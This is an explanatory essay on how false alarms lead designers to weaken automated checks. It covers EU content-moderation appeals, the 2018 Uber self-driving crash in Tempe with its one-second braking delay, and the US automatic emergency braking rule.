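Including defaults, 88% of the decisions went against the platform, compared with 59% of those in which staff could examine the content. Platforms lost 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases about removed posts and 63% of those about posts they had left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a newer overall figure of about three quarters for the year to September 2026. That figure combines wrongful removals with harmful posts left online, so it doesn't show that wrongful removals became more common.

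Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven dispute bodies are currently free for users, while the platform pays the fees whichever side wins. They argue that these fees encourage the bodies to handle many disputes instead of deciding each one well, and they call for empirical research before the problem becomes serious.

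Even a successful appeal can come too late to be much use. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and platforms don't have to follow its decisions. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred the nipples as the rules required. The photographer disputed the removal in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

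An appeal can correct an error that a silent block would leave in place. The author can supply context that the screen lacked, and someone else can judge the post again. YouTube, for instance, gives appeals to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. Appeals also help platforms find faulty software. Meta tracks how often it grants appeals against its automated systems, and its engineers may investigate if the rate looks abnormal.

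False alarms can go unnoticed when software blocks something without telling the person affected. For example, a platform that demotes a post leaves it online but shows it to fewer people, so the author may never notice. In the first half of 2025, Facebook's software demoted 22,643 posts in the EU under its rules on suicide and self-injury. Users complained about 4,784 of these demotions, and Meta lifted 3,285 (69%) of them. Few of these users could have had the decision changed without notice and a way to complain.

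The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission gave Meta four months to simplify how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. But wrongful account suspensions remain a problem, as Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms gave it enough material to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. In most of the others, the platform did not provide the post that led to the suspension, so the centre could not tell whether the suspension was a false alarm.

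## The 2018 Uber test-car crash and a delay added against false alarms

Meta reduced its wrongful removals partly by having its software act less often. Uber made a similar choice with its self-driving test cars, programming them to wait one second before responding to an emergency so that they wouldn't brake hard for hazards that weren't there. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

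The crash illustrates a further harm of false alarms. Designers who expect many of them may weaken the alarm, which then fails when the danger is real. However, the delay was only one of several failures in Tempe, and others probably mattered more. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

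### From first detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software and sensors, including radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat. The software both planned the car's path and screened that path for collisions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
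|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
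| 1.2 | 43 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began the delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Gave up control when the operator took the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a likely goal, such as following a lane. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also had no goal for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. As a result, the software took 4.4 seconds after first detecting her to recognize an emergency.

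### One second of "action suppression"

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and could increase that deceleration by at most 5 m/s² per second. When it detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression, withholding braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

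This was a reasonable concern, because real emergencies are rare. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. If the software had falsely detected an emergency once every 1,000 miles, the cars would have made about 560 needless hard stops on this route. A needless stop can also cause a crash. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of the 25 followed needless braking, or how often the software raised false alarms.

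If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

These rules worked badly together. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software could use, and waiting a second would increase the braking required. The software would therefore not brake hard for a real hazard unless the hazard partly cleared during that second.

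In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres during the delay. It was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, which accounts for most of the drop in speed before impact.

The software also gave the operator no alert when the delay began. A false warning does far less harm than a false hard stop, so Uber could have sounded the alert immediately while still delaying the braking.

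### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched these systems off whenever its own software was driving, for technical reasons unrelated to the false alarms that led to the delay. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not decide which system's commands took priority.

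Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product at about 43 mph, the system's top speed for detecting pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course. A standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

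### The operator as the last safeguard

With Volvo's system off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. Its procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contained no such activity.

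The NTSB describes her distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She had not needed to do anything on the tablet for 19 minutes, the opposite of the problem in hospitals, where staff may stop responding because alarms sound too often.

Uber had removed another safeguard about five months earlier, when it reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events, and might also have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone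 had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

### Probable cause and the effect of earlier braking

NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
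- ineffective oversight of operators
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency

It named two further factors: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transportation department.

The delay does not appear in this statement. The NTSB accepts that briefly delaying braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objects that the delay, together with not braking when braking could only soften a crash, left fewer safeguards in place.

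Earlier braking would probably have changed the outcome, but removing only the delay might not have. The software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown one second sooner. The table shows the car's approximate speed on reaching Herzberg if it had instead braked as soon as it detected the emergency, assuming she was still in its path.

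| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time | 30–35 mph |
| The faster build-up that Uber later allowed, with the same maximum | about 22 mph |
| The car's full braking power, applied instantly | Stops just short |

Uber's original limits made so much difference because under them braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time available. No real car reaches full braking instantly, so avoiding the crash would probably have required recognizing the danger earlier or slowing enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

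According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and could have stopped the car by braking fully about 2 seconds before impact.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. Its engineers had shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. The new software also braked to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and braking could build up four times as fast. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

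Uber and Volvo also resolved the conflict between their systems so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies set rules for which system's braking command took priority. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The result doesn't show how much removing the delay contributed, because the software also recognised her much sooner.

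The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This suggests it could have done without the delay, at least at low speed. The evidence is limited because the cars were driving a short loop at little more than half their former top speed, and because better object recognition may have prevented some false alarms.

### A US rule that tests for both errors

Regulators can also give developers a reason to weaken an alarm. California requires companies to report each year how often their automated systems disengage during tests. The NTSB notes the criticism that a developer could improve its figures by raising the threshold for disengaging.

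A federal rule for ordinary new cars limits both kinds of error. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. The rule requires automatic emergency braking and sets tests for it, including these:

| Test | Car's speed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
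| Stopped car ahead, driver doesn't brake | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right, in daylight or darkness | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the left, in daylight | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of unneeded braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of unneeded braking |

The last two are the tests for false activation. Road crews cover trenches with steel plates, which a car can safely drive over. The parked cars are 4.5 metres apart, leaving ample room to drive between them. The limit of 0.25 g, about a third of the maximum braking that Uber's software could use, permits a brief touch of the brakes but not a hard stop.

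A car couldn't pass all the tests by never braking or by braking for everything, because these two check for needless braking. But they cover only two situations on a dry track in daylight, so they can't show how often a car brakes needlessly in everyday traffic. The test conditions also exclude bridges and overhead signs, so a car that brakes for those could still pass.

The collision tests have gaps too. Herzberg crossed from the left, in the dark, in front of a car travelling at about 70 km/h. The rule requires pedestrian braking to operate at that speed, but its crossing tests go up to only 60 km/h, and the test with a pedestrian crossing from the left takes place only in daylight.

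Manufacturers generally may not provide a switch that turns the system off, except in police vehicles and for certain modes such as towing. Drivers who get false alarms therefore can't turn the system off, as some users of coding agents did with their checks. This protects drivers from misses but makes false alarms harder to avoid, so the limits on false activation matter more.

Carmakers argue that the rule will cause more false alarms. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that an industry group, several manufacturers and the supplier Bosch objected to the rule's high test speeds and strict requirements. Their concern has a physical basis. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance v²/2a to stop, so it must start braking when a stationary obstacle is v/2a seconds away. At 0.9 g, that is about 0.6 seconds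 at 40 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 80 km/h. At twice the speed, the system must predict a collision twice as early, when the prediction is less certain. Better sensors and software can reduce this uncertainty, so the braking times alone don't determine how many more false alarms the rule would cause.

The rule is in force, but cars don't have to meet it until September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major manufacturers until September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which could help settle the carmakers' objection.

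Nearly all new light vehicles have some form of emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to install it. So the proposed extension would mainly postpone the requirement that these systems perform well in the tests, including the two for false activation. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" that puts road users in further danger.
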